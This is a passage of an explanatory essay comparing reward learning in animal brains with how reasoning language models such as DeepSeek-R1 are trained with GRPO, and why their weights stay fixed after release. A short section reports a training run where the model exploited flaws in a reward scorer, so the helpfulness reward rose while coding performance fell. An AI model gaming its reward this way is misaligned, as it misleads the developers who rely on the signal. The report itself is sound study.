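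There is clearer evidence that reward can adjust how people learn. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* reports an experiment in which people's scores depended on how they learned a movement. Participants raised or lowered their learning rates, depending on which earned rewards or avoided punishments, and this effect developed gradually during training. The training changed how people learned rather than a particular response, although they were learning a movement, not learning to reason.

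### Learning from reward in old age

Older adults still learn from reward, but on average less well than younger ones. The review *Motivational Influences on Performance Monitoring and Cognitive Control Across the Adult Lifespan* concludes that they have more difficulty processing prediction errors than rewards. In several brain-imaging studies, the ventral striatum of older people was less sensitive to these errors. Samanez-Larkin, Worthy and colleagues (2014), in *Adult age differences in frontostriatal representation of prediction error*, likewise found age differences in the brain's response to prediction errors but not to reward outcomes. This matters because, according to the theory, synapses change in response to the error rather than the reward itself. de Boer, Axelsson and colleagues (2017), in *Attenuation of dopamine-modulated prefrontal value signals underlies probabilistic reward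 learning deficits*, trace part of the problem to weaker value signals in the prefrontal cortex.

It is less clear which kind of feedback older people have trouble learning from. One experiment in the review found that they learned less from rewards but not from punishments. Lerner, Sojitra and Gluck say in *How age affects reinforcement learning* (2018) that later evidence shows difficulties with both.

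Drug studies suggest that dopamine is part of the explanation. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* describes an earlier experiment in which older people took either levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Those on levodopa learned better from rewards and had larger prediction-error signals in the striatum than those on haloperidol. But some of the difference could be due to haloperidol doing harm rather than levodopa helping.

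Some apparent learning problems may be memory problems. *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay* argues that working memory fades faster in older people and that this can look like a learning deficit. Someone who forgets which answer was right will repeat the mistake even if their reinforcement system works well.

According to *Activating Developmental Reserve Capacity Via Cognitive Training or Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, older adults improve about as much as younger ones on the working memory tasks they practise, and they keep the gains for months. However, they are less likely to show any benefit on other tasks.

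### Working memory and habit instead of reinforcement

Researchers may confuse memory with reinforcement in people of any age. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. The participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at a time. Working memory can easily handle two pictures but not six, so performance with six should depend more on a slower process, which most researchers assumed to be reinforcement learning.

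Collins examined which mistakes people made. Each picture had two wrong keys, and a learner that lowers its estimate of a key's value after every failure should avoid the wrong key it has tried more often. People did this when they had few pictures to learn, but in four of the five datasets with sets of six pictures, they did not do it for those sets. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in learning large sets were more often ones they had already made repeatedly.

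The best-fitting model combined working memory with a habit that strengthens with each choice, whatever the outcome. The habit follows the same formula as the prediction in the juice example, except that the reward always counts as 1. Suppose the link between a picture and a wrong key has a strength of 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1. When someone presses that key, ordinary reinforcement would count the reward as 0 and reduce the strength to 0.18, but the habit formula increases it to 0.28.

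On its own, such a habit performed at chance in Collins's simulations. But if working memory guides a person to the right key most of the time, the habit strengthens the right response because the person makes it more often. Together, the two look much like reinforcement learning. The same model also did best in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

If Collins is right, reward still shapes lasting habits, but only through choices that people make while they remember what worked. That would weaken the claim that each reward directly adjusts the relevant synapses, but it wouldn't refute the gating account, because the model doesn't explain how people learn what to keep in working memory. Collins also accepts that reinforcement may be present but hard to detect in these tasks. A model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted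 less well overall. When researchers delay the test until working memory can no longer help, the results are consistent with standard accounts of reinforcement.

### Performing a skill after learning it

If reward signals were needed every time someone used a skill, a brain would depend on them much more than a released language model does. Neely and colleagues found evidence against such dependence in the striatum. They trained mice on the visual cortex task and used light to suppress neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, which receives input from that area, on a random half of trials. The success rate of these mice rose only from 29.3 to 33.3 per cent, while that of control mice rose from 39.7 to 69.7 per cent. The impaired mice learned the task after the researchers stopped the suppression. Other mice learned normally when the researchers suppressed a neighbouring part of the striatum.

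The researchers then let the mice learn before suppressing the dorsomedial striatum in the same session. The success rate was 59.6 per cent before the suppression and 64.4 per cent during it, a difference well within chance. So this region was necessary for learning the patterns but not for producing them once learned. The experiment included only four mice in each group, and it manipulated the striatum as a whole rather than dopamine.

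The levodopa study offers similar evidence about dopamine, since the drug did not affect how older adults used what they had already learned. But it is still unclear whether dopamine supports only learning or also performance. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) reconsiders the common view that dopamine in the striatum supports both. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and have trouble with movements they have made all their lives, which is hard to explain if dopamine matters only for learning.

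Lifelong learning also requires the brain to leave some old learning unchanged. Pisupati and Niv describe a theory in which people and animals sort experience into contexts, and a new outcome changes only what they have learned about the current context. This allows fast learning without fast forgetting, but it can also preserve unwanted learning. Pisupati and Niv mention outdated fears and old associations with drugs, and these drug associations may help explain why people relapse into addiction.

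### Learning during sleep

Brains also learn after an experience ends. In replay, neurons that were active during the experience become active again in a similar pattern while the animal rests or sleeps. Athalye and colleagues cite work by Gulati and others in which reward influenced which neurons became active again during sleep. This reactivation helped the brain identify the neurons responsible for success and led to new dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive many of their connections. Some credit assignment may therefore happen hours after the reward.

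Athalye and colleagues trained the mice on consecutive days, and they acknowledge that the growth in shared activity could reflect changes in the cortex during sleep. The dopamine came within seconds of the pattern, but the experiment can't show how much of the lasting change happened then.

Brains seem to learn both immediately and in batches, which makes the contrast with machine learning models, which learn in batches, less sharp. Even so, an animal replays experiences from its own life at night, and it has already changed by the time it wakes.

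### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? In mice, stimulating dopamine neurons directly strengthened a chosen pattern of brain activity. In people, reward clearly affects learning, but some of its influence may pass through working memory. That it trains people's choice of thoughts is still mostly an inference from models.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? Some learning shows within a session, but sleep may contribute to what lasts. Older adults still learn from outcomes, with weaker responses to prediction errors.

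3. Does the change last without re-reading? Yes. The mice built on earlier sessions, and older adults keep the gains from working memory training for months.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? The planning experiments address this most directly, but feedback that also shows the right answer can't separate reinforcement from instruction.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Often, because brains can protect what they learned in other contexts. Skills transfer poorly to unfamiliar tasks, however, and apparently more poorly in old age.

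6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? Yes, including the experience that the brain replays during sleep, although people can also learn from advice.

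## How reasoning models are reinforced, and why their weights are then fixed

Researchers can inspect a reasoning model's reward, its training algorithm and the text of its reasoning, whereas they can't watch a reward change a person's habits of thought. The best-documented early example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company described R1's training in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential" in the field.

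### Rewarding a chain of thought

DeepSeek began with V3 Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. The researchers first trained it into an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with no example answers to imitate. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. It wrote in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

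The reward had two parts. One was a verifiable reward, which for a mathematics answer was 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The other rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the correct markers. Neither part scored the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would limit the model to human ways of solving problems, so they let it find its own.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model produced 8,192 answers at a time, 16 to each question. The researchers split these at random into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once per batch, so even during training, no answer changed the weights on its own. After 10,400 updates, the model had learned from about 5.3 million answers.

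### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. In a simplified form, close to the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), training adjusts the weights to increase J:

J(θ) = average of min(ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

Here θ stands for the weights, i numbers the answers in a group, and t numbers the tokens in an answer. The average runs over the tokens of each answer and then over all the answers. The reward for answer i is rᵢ, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better or worse an answer did than the rest of its group. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the answer.

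The remaining symbol, ε, limits how much one set of answers can change the model. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearest limit, and min takes the smaller of the two products. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10. Once training has raised this to 0.12, the ratio is 1.2 and a further rise no longer increases J. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one stage of R1's training, because a much smaller value kept the model from learning from many tokens. The full formula also subtracts a small penalty if the model moves too far from a reference copy of itself. The researchers replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 updates.

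Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If we ignore the formatting reward, the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. A wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and all the tokens in the six wrong ones less likely.

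The numerator is a reward prediction error, with the group's mean as the prediction. An animal builds its prediction from past experience, whereas GRPO calculates a new one from simultaneous attempts at the same question.

### What the score can't single out

GRPO gives every step in an answer the same credit, whether or not that step helped. If a correct answer contains a clever substitution, a pointless detour and two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, all of them get +1.73. If a wrong answer reasons perfectly until a slip in the last line, its good steps get −0.58 along with the slip.

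It relies on comparison across many answers, much as PBWM does across many trials. If all eight answers begin by restating the question, that habit gains 2 × 1.73 and loses 6 × 0.58, for a net change of zero. If both correct answers check the units but only one wrong answer does, checking gains 3.46 and loses 0.58, so it becomes more likely. (This assumes the answers are equally long.) Unlike an eligibility trace, the credit doesn't fade with distance, so a good decision at the start of a long answer gets as much credit as one at the end.

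An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is designed to assign credit more precisely. It trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, so that a token can get credit as soon as it raises the predicted reward. Dopamine neurons similarly respond to cues that predict reward. DeepSeek dropped the second network because it was usually about as big as the model being trained, and because the model may later reject its early reasoning, which makes the final reward hard to predict.

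PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how quickly credit fades from token to token. At the usual value of 0.95, credit halves about every 14 tokens, which is very fast for an answer thousands of tokens long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 but nearly as well with λ at 1, where credit doesn't fade.

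How strongly GRPO reinforces an answer depends on how the others in its group did:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to these methods, describes a proposal to leave out this division. A rare success on a hard question would then count for less, even though it may be the most useful answer in the batch.

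### What reinforcement changed in R1

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor, when the researchers combined several attempts at each problem. Later models have scored higher, but at the time these results were striking evidence of how much a simple reward for correct answers could improve a model.

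The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model began to recheck its work and try other methods, although training did not directly reward either behavior. This shows reward changing the course of thought more clearly than any of the human experiments described earlier.

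Guo and colleagues seem to go too far in attributing the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation. They doubled the maximum answer length after about 8,200 updates, and both length and performance jumped at that point. The word "wait", almost absent early in training, also became much more common after update 8,000. V3 Base had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models that other people had posted on the web. Reinforcement probably selected and strengthened habits that the model could already produce occasionally.

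R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the researchers alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and added rewards for helpfulness, safety and keeping to one language. The finished model scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero, but did far better on tests of user preference.

### How training recipes have changed since

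GRPO remains in use, but developers now apply it to longer tasks and combine it with other methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. DeepSeek then combines the experts through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to each next token. This gives the student guidance on every token, which GRPO can't provide, but the student learns by imitation rather than from reward.

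Many tasks now involve a series of actions with software tools, and some take much longer than others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training some of its models on attempts as they finished, so that computers didn't sit idle waiting for the longest ones. A model's weights can therefore change while it is partway through a task. Those changes come from rewards for other, completed attempts, and all of this happens before release, so the process is less like an animal's learning than it looks.

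The choice of problems may now matter more than the algorithm. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used no new algorithm after pretraining and attributed "essentially all" of the improvement to better synthetic data and practice environments. If that is right, progress in reasoning depends heavily on tasks that developers design and can check automatically, unlike most of what users ask for.

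### What stops at release

*DeepSeek-R1* describes training software with four parts. One generates answers, another runs the reward model and the reference copy, another checks answers against fixed rules, and the last changes the weights. A chatbot service needs only the part that generates answers, so nothing in it turns a user's praise or correction into a reward or uses it to change the weights.

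This was still the usual arrangement in 2026. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, describes the standard model as a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its use. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning only as a future possibility. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the evidence is a journalist's report in Transformer, which is weaker than the developers' own documents would be.

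Developers can use logged conversations to train later models, so the experience a model accumulates in use isn't always "simply discarded", contrary to what Dong and colleagues say. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers to train the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. Some of the questions came from users who had agreed to share their data. But DeepSeek used an earlier model of its own to choose the better answer in each pair, so users influenced which questions the training covered but not which answers it rewarded.

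### Why developers fix the weights

User feedback is hard to turn into a reliable reward. Dong and colleagues point out that real use rarely produces a numerical score and that the developer usually can't access the user's files and software to check what happened. GRPO has a more basic problem because a user normally sees only one answer. In a group of one, the mean equals the reward, so the advantage is zero whatever the user thought of the answer. Other algorithms can learn from single answers, but a single rating is still weak evidence. When DeepSeek built its helpfulness data, it had the judging model compare each pair of answers four times, averaged the results, and discarded pairs without a clear winner.

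A model can learn to exploit flaws in even a carefully prepared reward scorer. In one DeepSeek run where this happened, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage.

The same run shows the risk of updating one set of weights that many people share. A change that makes answers more pleasing to some users could make the model worse at programming for everyone else. Separate copies would avoid this, but each copy of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, would take up 800 gigabytes, even at half a byte for each of its 1.6 trillion weights.

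A cheaper option is to freeze the main weights and train a small add-on for each customer, which according to Transformer takes no more memory than a short phone video. Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini this way. These add-ons suit small adjustments better than large new skills, but they let customers share a model and still have their own weight changes.

Cost is a weaker reason for fixing the weights than it first appears. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 processors and cost $202,000 by DeepSeek's estimate, excluding the pretraining of V3 Base. Each update took about 70 seconds and cost about $19, or 4 cents for each answer in the batch. A company could afford this for updates pooled across users, but could hardly afford a separate batch of 512 answers every time one user made a correction.

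Updates are also easily destabilized. A system that serves users is designed to generate text quickly, and the probabilities it calculates can differ slightly from those the training software calculates for the same text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a source of instability. The mismatch grows when the model has changed since it wrote the answers, so DeepSeek excludes wrong answers that differ too much from what the current model would write.

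*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes a GRPO training run that generated answers with low-precision arithmetic, in which the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 15.4 per cent at iteration 15 to 0.2 per cent at iteration 30. This was a single run, and other settings may be much safer. Researchers in a laboratory can go back to an earlier checkpoint after such a failure, but if a model kept training while in use, users might get the damaged version before anyone noticed. This is one reason developers would have to keep retesting it.

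The remaining worry is that users could manipulate a model through feedback. Transformer argues that if every piece of feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning can weaken the safety protections of a publicly released model. The danger is plausible, but users who only rate answers don't control the training data, unlike someone who fine-tunes a model. Neither source tests how many dishonest ratings it would take to corrupt a model, or whether filtering could stop them.

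These reasons count most strongly against updating a model immediately on feedback from individual users. They count less against slower updates that pool feedback from many people, because a developer can filter the feedback and test the new model before anyone relies on it.

### Release cycles as slow, pooled learning

A developer that releases a series of models can learn from experience even though each model stays fixed. It collects failures and useful conversations, builds new training tasks, and releases a successor. This process is slow, and the successor may not inherit the earlier model's weights.

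For example, after R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the model to write solutions to a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. The researchers then went back to V3 Base, something an animal cannot do with its brain, and trained it on these solutions and about 200,000 other examples. The final model therefore learned by imitation the habits that reward had strengthened in the earlier one.

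Dong and colleagues tested a faster cycle on small models with up to 8 billion weights. The models played two puzzle games without being told the rules, then wrote down lessons from their attempts. A frozen copy of the model, given these lessons in its context window, served as a teacher. The researchers trained the model to match the teacher's answers without seeing the lessons, then had it play again. Success rates rose over successive rounds, and in one game the answers shrank to about 70 per cent of their original length by the third round.

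The method needs no numerical reward, which avoids one of the main obstacles to learning from users. But each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games, and the games always gave clear feedback on what had happened. It is much harder to tell whether advice to a user turned out well, especially if the user never comes back. Still, the delay between use and learning is partly a choice. Cursor, which makes programming software, already updates a model from live use much more often than a conventional release cycle would allow.

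### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? Before release, yes. GRPO makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more likely. After release, a user's praise or correction normally has no effect on the weights.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? In R1-Zero's training, usually within about 20 minutes. Feedback from users has to wait for a later model, if the developer uses it at all.

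3. Does the change last without re-reading? Yes, because it is in the weights.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? Yes. R1-Zero came to check and revise its reasoning far more often, although the reward couldn't identify which steps had helped.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Partly. Developers preserve abilities by combining expert models or by retraining on earlier solutions, but rewarding one quality can damage another.

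6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? During reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, but at problems that its developer chose. Any lessons from use are pooled across users and go to a successor.

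## Learning without synaptic change: the prefrontal cortex as a fast learner

Animals used to repeated reversals can switch their choice after a single trial, which suggests that a brain may not have to change its synapses every time it adapts. Recordings from monkeys support this idea by showing that neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep track of recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which is most of what a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. The brain therefore seems to have two systems that learn from reward, one in the activity of the prefrontal cortex and one in the synapses that dopamine modifies. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to be a learner in its own right.

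### One learning algorithm that trains another

The theory makes three assumptions. First, the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus form a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back and so carries information from one moment to the next. Second, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses by signalling reward prediction errors. Third, the animal faces a long series of related tasks.

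Wang and colleagues argue that under these conditions, slow learning produces a network whose activity alone can learn a new task from reward. This is meta-reinforcement learning. *RL²* (2016), a machine-learning paper that proposed a similar method, describes the weights as containing the fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing what it has learned about the current task.

### A two-armed bandit, trial by trial

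The simplest demonstration uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options that pay out with unknown probabilities. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network of 48 units on 20,000 of these problems, each lasting 100 trials. They drew the two probabilities at random and reset the network's activity for each problem.

On each trial the network received its last action, its last reward and the trial number. In visual tasks, it also received an observation, such as a picture. It produced a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward to come. An actor-critic algorithm, which represents dopamine in the theory, used the prediction errors to adjust the weights.

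The better option varied from problem to problem, so weights that always favoured the left option would do no better than chance on average. The network could do better only by using the rewards it had just received. Training therefore favoured weights that made the network keep a record of those rewards in its activity and use that record to choose.

The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new problems. The table shows one possible run. Its estimates are those of an ideal learner that initially considers all probabilities equally likely and so estimates an option's probability of winning as (wins + 1) ÷ (tries + 2).

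| Trial | Choice | Reward | Estimate for left afterwards | Estimate for right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Before trial 1 both estimates are 0.50, so the choice is arbitrary. The network picks left and gets no reward. On trial 2, the inputs "left" and "0" change its activity so that it is more likely to choose right. It chooses right and is rewarded, and the inputs "right" and "1" make it likely to choose right again. Getting no reward on trial 4 lowers the estimate for right, but that estimate is still well above the one for left, so the network keeps choosing right. No weight has changed, so if the researchers reset the activity at this point, the network would have to start again.

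The network need not calculate this formula, but according to *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), networks trained this way come to act like ideal learners. In the 2016 tests, the network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins method, which is optimal for this problem. The researchers averaged the best 5 of 100 training runs, selected on a separate set of problems, so a typical run would have done worse. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

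### How training shapes the fast learner

The fast procedure exploits whatever the training problems had in common. In one version of the bandit, the two probabilities always added up to 1, so a loss on the left was also evidence in favour of the right. An ideal learner would raise its estimate for right to 0.67 after the first loss in the table, without having tried it. Networks trained on such problems did better on them than networks trained on unrelated probabilities, but did worse when the probabilities were unrelated, because they relied on a pattern that was absent.

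Networks can also learn when to explore. In a problem with 11 options, one gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1. The exact amount from the last option identified the one that gave 5. A reward of 0.2, for example, meant that it was option 2. On the first trial, choosing the informative option yielded 0.85 less on average than guessing among the others. The trained network chose it once and then received 5 on each of the four remaining trials.

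*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) notes that this kind of training can also be described as teaching a network to deal with not knowing which task it is facing. On that description, the network with fixed weights is inferring which task it faces from a familiar range, and "learning" may be too strong a word. Whichever word we use, fast adaptation should help less as a new task gets further from those in training. Wang and colleagues did find some generalisation to different odds in the same game. Networks trained on probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well with 0.4 and 0.6, where the better option is harder to identify.

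### Matches with animals and people

In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared such networks with six sets of findings from animals and people, keeping the weights fixed during testing. One set came from an experiment by Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After six trials, a new pair replaced them. At first the monkeys took several trials to learn which object in each pair was right, but after a lot of practice they needed only one. Of the 50 networks, only 14 learned to do the same with pictures they had never seen, and the published learning curves average those 14.

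Like people, the network learned faster when payoffs changed often, relying more on the latest outcome. Training had adjusted its weights at a learning rate of 0.00005, but produced a learning process whose effective rate was orders of magnitude higher.

In the two-step task, a first choice leads to one of two places, one more rewarding than the other. Suppose left leads to place A on 80 per cent of trials and right leads to place B equally often. An animal goes left, ends up at B, and gets a reward. Simple reinforcement would make it go left again, because it went left before the reward. An animal that knows the layout and uses it would go right, because right usually leads to B. Rats tend to behave in this second way, and so did the network, even though it was trained with a simple reinforcement algorithm.

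The theory also explains why dopamine sometimes reflects knowledge that an animal hasn't acquired through direct experience. In a study by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys saw two targets, only one of which was rewarded at any time. When the monkeys discovered that one target's reward had changed, their dopamine response to the other changed too, before they had tried it again. The network's prediction errors followed the same pattern because its predictions came from recurrent activity, which represented the fact that the targets swap roles.

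In an experiment by Stopper and colleagues, blocking dopamine when one lever delivered food made rats choose that lever less often, and triggering dopamine when it failed to deliver had the opposite effect. The usual explanation is that dopamine changed the rats' synapses. Wang and colleagues reproduced the results in a simulated network with fixed weights by altering the prediction error it received as an input. Dopamine might therefore carry information about rewards to the fast learner as well as train it slowly. If so, a quick change in choice after dopamine stimulation doesn't prove that synapses changed.

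These matches are qualitative, and most of the simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. Similar activity can result from a different kind of training. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, trained 40 recurrent networks to imitate a statistical model's choices, without reinforcement. The networks' activity resembled recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In both the networks and the monkeys, the activity accumulated evidence over several trials that the better option had changed. This resemblance supports the idea that the prefrontal cortex learns through its activity, but it doesn't show what trained the cortex to do so.

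### Blocking plasticity and silencing activity in mice

A direct test has to interfere with synaptic change and with activity separately. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that lies above the eyes and contains neurons that represent value. Thirsty mice licked a spout on the left or right for water. On each trial, the chance that a spout received a new reward was, for example, 60 per cent on one side and 10 per cent on the other, and these probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal. Over many sessions, the mice learned to base their choices more on which side had recently given water.

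The researchers blocked plasticity with a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need this enzyme in order to strengthen. The light stops new strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. Five mice received the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 training sessions. They performed about as well as five control mice in the first five sessions but then fell behind and were slower to learn to use recent rewards. The same treatment made no detectable difference in five other mice that were already experts.

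The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of six expert mice between choices, on about 13 per cent of trials, chosen at random. On those trials the influence of past rewards largely disappeared, and the mice fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

| Intervention in the orbitofrontal cortex | Improvement across sessions | Adjustment to rewards within a session |
|---|---|---|
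| Blocking plasticity during training | slower | developed more slowly |
| Blocking plasticity in experts | not tested | no detectable change |
| Silencing activity in experts | not tested | largely lost on the affected trials |

Meta-reinforcement learning predicts this pattern, and the pattern is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between recordings and simulations. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* independently supports the role of neural activity. When researchers silenced the same region in foraging mice, the animals stopped inferring the hidden state of a site and reacted directly to what they had just encountered.

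The experiment doesn't show that expert mice adapt without any synaptic change. Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that the light leaves some forms of plasticity intact, including short-lived changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. Synapses in other regions, such as the striatum, could also change from trial to trial. The mice largely regained their use of past rewards on the trials after the silencing. If activity in the orbitofrontal cortex had been the only record of those rewards, silencing it should have erased that record, so another region presumably kept a copy, in its activity or its synapses.

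### Whether dopamine trains the fast learner

Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity but did not manipulate dopamine, so their results don't show what guides the slow changes. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, manipulated dopamine in highly trained mice on a two-step task. Rewards strongly affected what the mice chose next, and their dopamine responses looked like prediction errors based on knowledge of the task. Yet neither activating nor inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome changed later choices.

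This counts against the idea that each burst of dopamine directly adjusts the next choice. At least in this task, it also counts against the version of the theory in which dopamine carries information about rewards to the fast learner. It fits poorly with the rat experiment by Stopper and colleagues. The main version of the theory is still viable, because the taste of a reward could supply the same information. The mice were already experts, so dopamine could have trained them earlier.

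Blanco-Pozo and colleagues favour a different account of that earlier training. In their model, the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next, and so learns to track which side is currently rewarded. Dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, which learn what to do in each case. The model reproduced their results. On this account, the cortex uses reward mostly as information about the world, and its slow learning resembles a language model's pretraining more than its reinforcement learning.

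Deciding between the two accounts would require interfering with dopamine while animals are still learning how to learn. Wang and colleagues predicted that disrupting dopamine early in training would stop animals from developing the kind of behaviour rats show in the two-step task.

Another objection is that their networks learned by backpropagation, which traces errors backwards through the network in a way most neuroscientists doubt the brain can. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* proposes networks meant to avoid this problem. The objection weakens the simulations as a model of how synapses change, but not the finding that activity can carry out the fast learning.

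### The slow loop

During its tests, the simulated prefrontal cortex is in much the same position as a released language model. Its weights are fixed, and resetting its activity removes everything it has learned about the current problem. Language models can also use rewards that appear in their context window, so brains and released models both have a form of fast adaptation that doesn't require lasting changes to their connections. They differ more clearly in that the slow loop keeps running in a brain, so the problems an animal faces now can change how it learns from later ones.

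The results from the expert mice suggest that stopping the slow loop does little harm while the task stays familiar. It should do more harm when an animal meets a new kind of rule. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded four rats in this situation. The rats first learned which of three areas in a maze gave the most reward. The researchers then added a rule that an area gave less reward the longer a rat stayed in it, and recovered when the rat went to another.

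On the first day, the rats mostly stayed in an area until the rewards ran out. By days five to seven, they often left a good area for a short visit elsewhere and then came back, even if the other area had just given them a reward. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also changed. At first, rewards and missed rewards had opposite effects on the neural estimate of whether to leave. Later, both moved it towards leaving. In three of the four rats, the estimate also came to reset more strongly when the rat entered a different area, before the rat found out whether it would get a reward there.

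The rats took days to change what they concluded from a reward, as one would expect from a slow loop. But Sun and colleagues did not measure synapses, so they can't show that synaptic change was responsible. A released language model could perhaps work out such a rule within one conversation, especially if its training included similar rules. Because its weights are fixed, though, it would have to work out the rule again in the next conversation.

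### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? In the theory it does so twice, by slowly training the synapses and by changing activity from trial to trial. It is still uncertain whether dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex or mainly the basal ganglia.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? The fast learner can adapt on the next trial. Improvements in how it learns take many sessions.

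3. Does the change last without re-reading? What the network holds only in its activity disappears when that activity is reset. What the slow loop teaches remains in the synapses.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? It alters what an animal infers from an outcome and when it explores, which is closer to a habit of reasoning than to a stored fact. The experiments involve only simple choices, though.

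5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Experience with related tasks makes new ones much faster to learn, but a network trained on one pattern does worse when the pattern is absent.

6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? Yes, in both loops, although in the experiments the researchers choose the series of tasks.

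## Learning from reward inside the context window

Like the simulated prefrontal network, a released language model can learn from reward with fixed weights if its context window contains its earlier attempts and their scores. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The model's policy π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, becomes π(a | s, C), where C is the context. Each scored attempt adds to C and can therefore change what the model does next.

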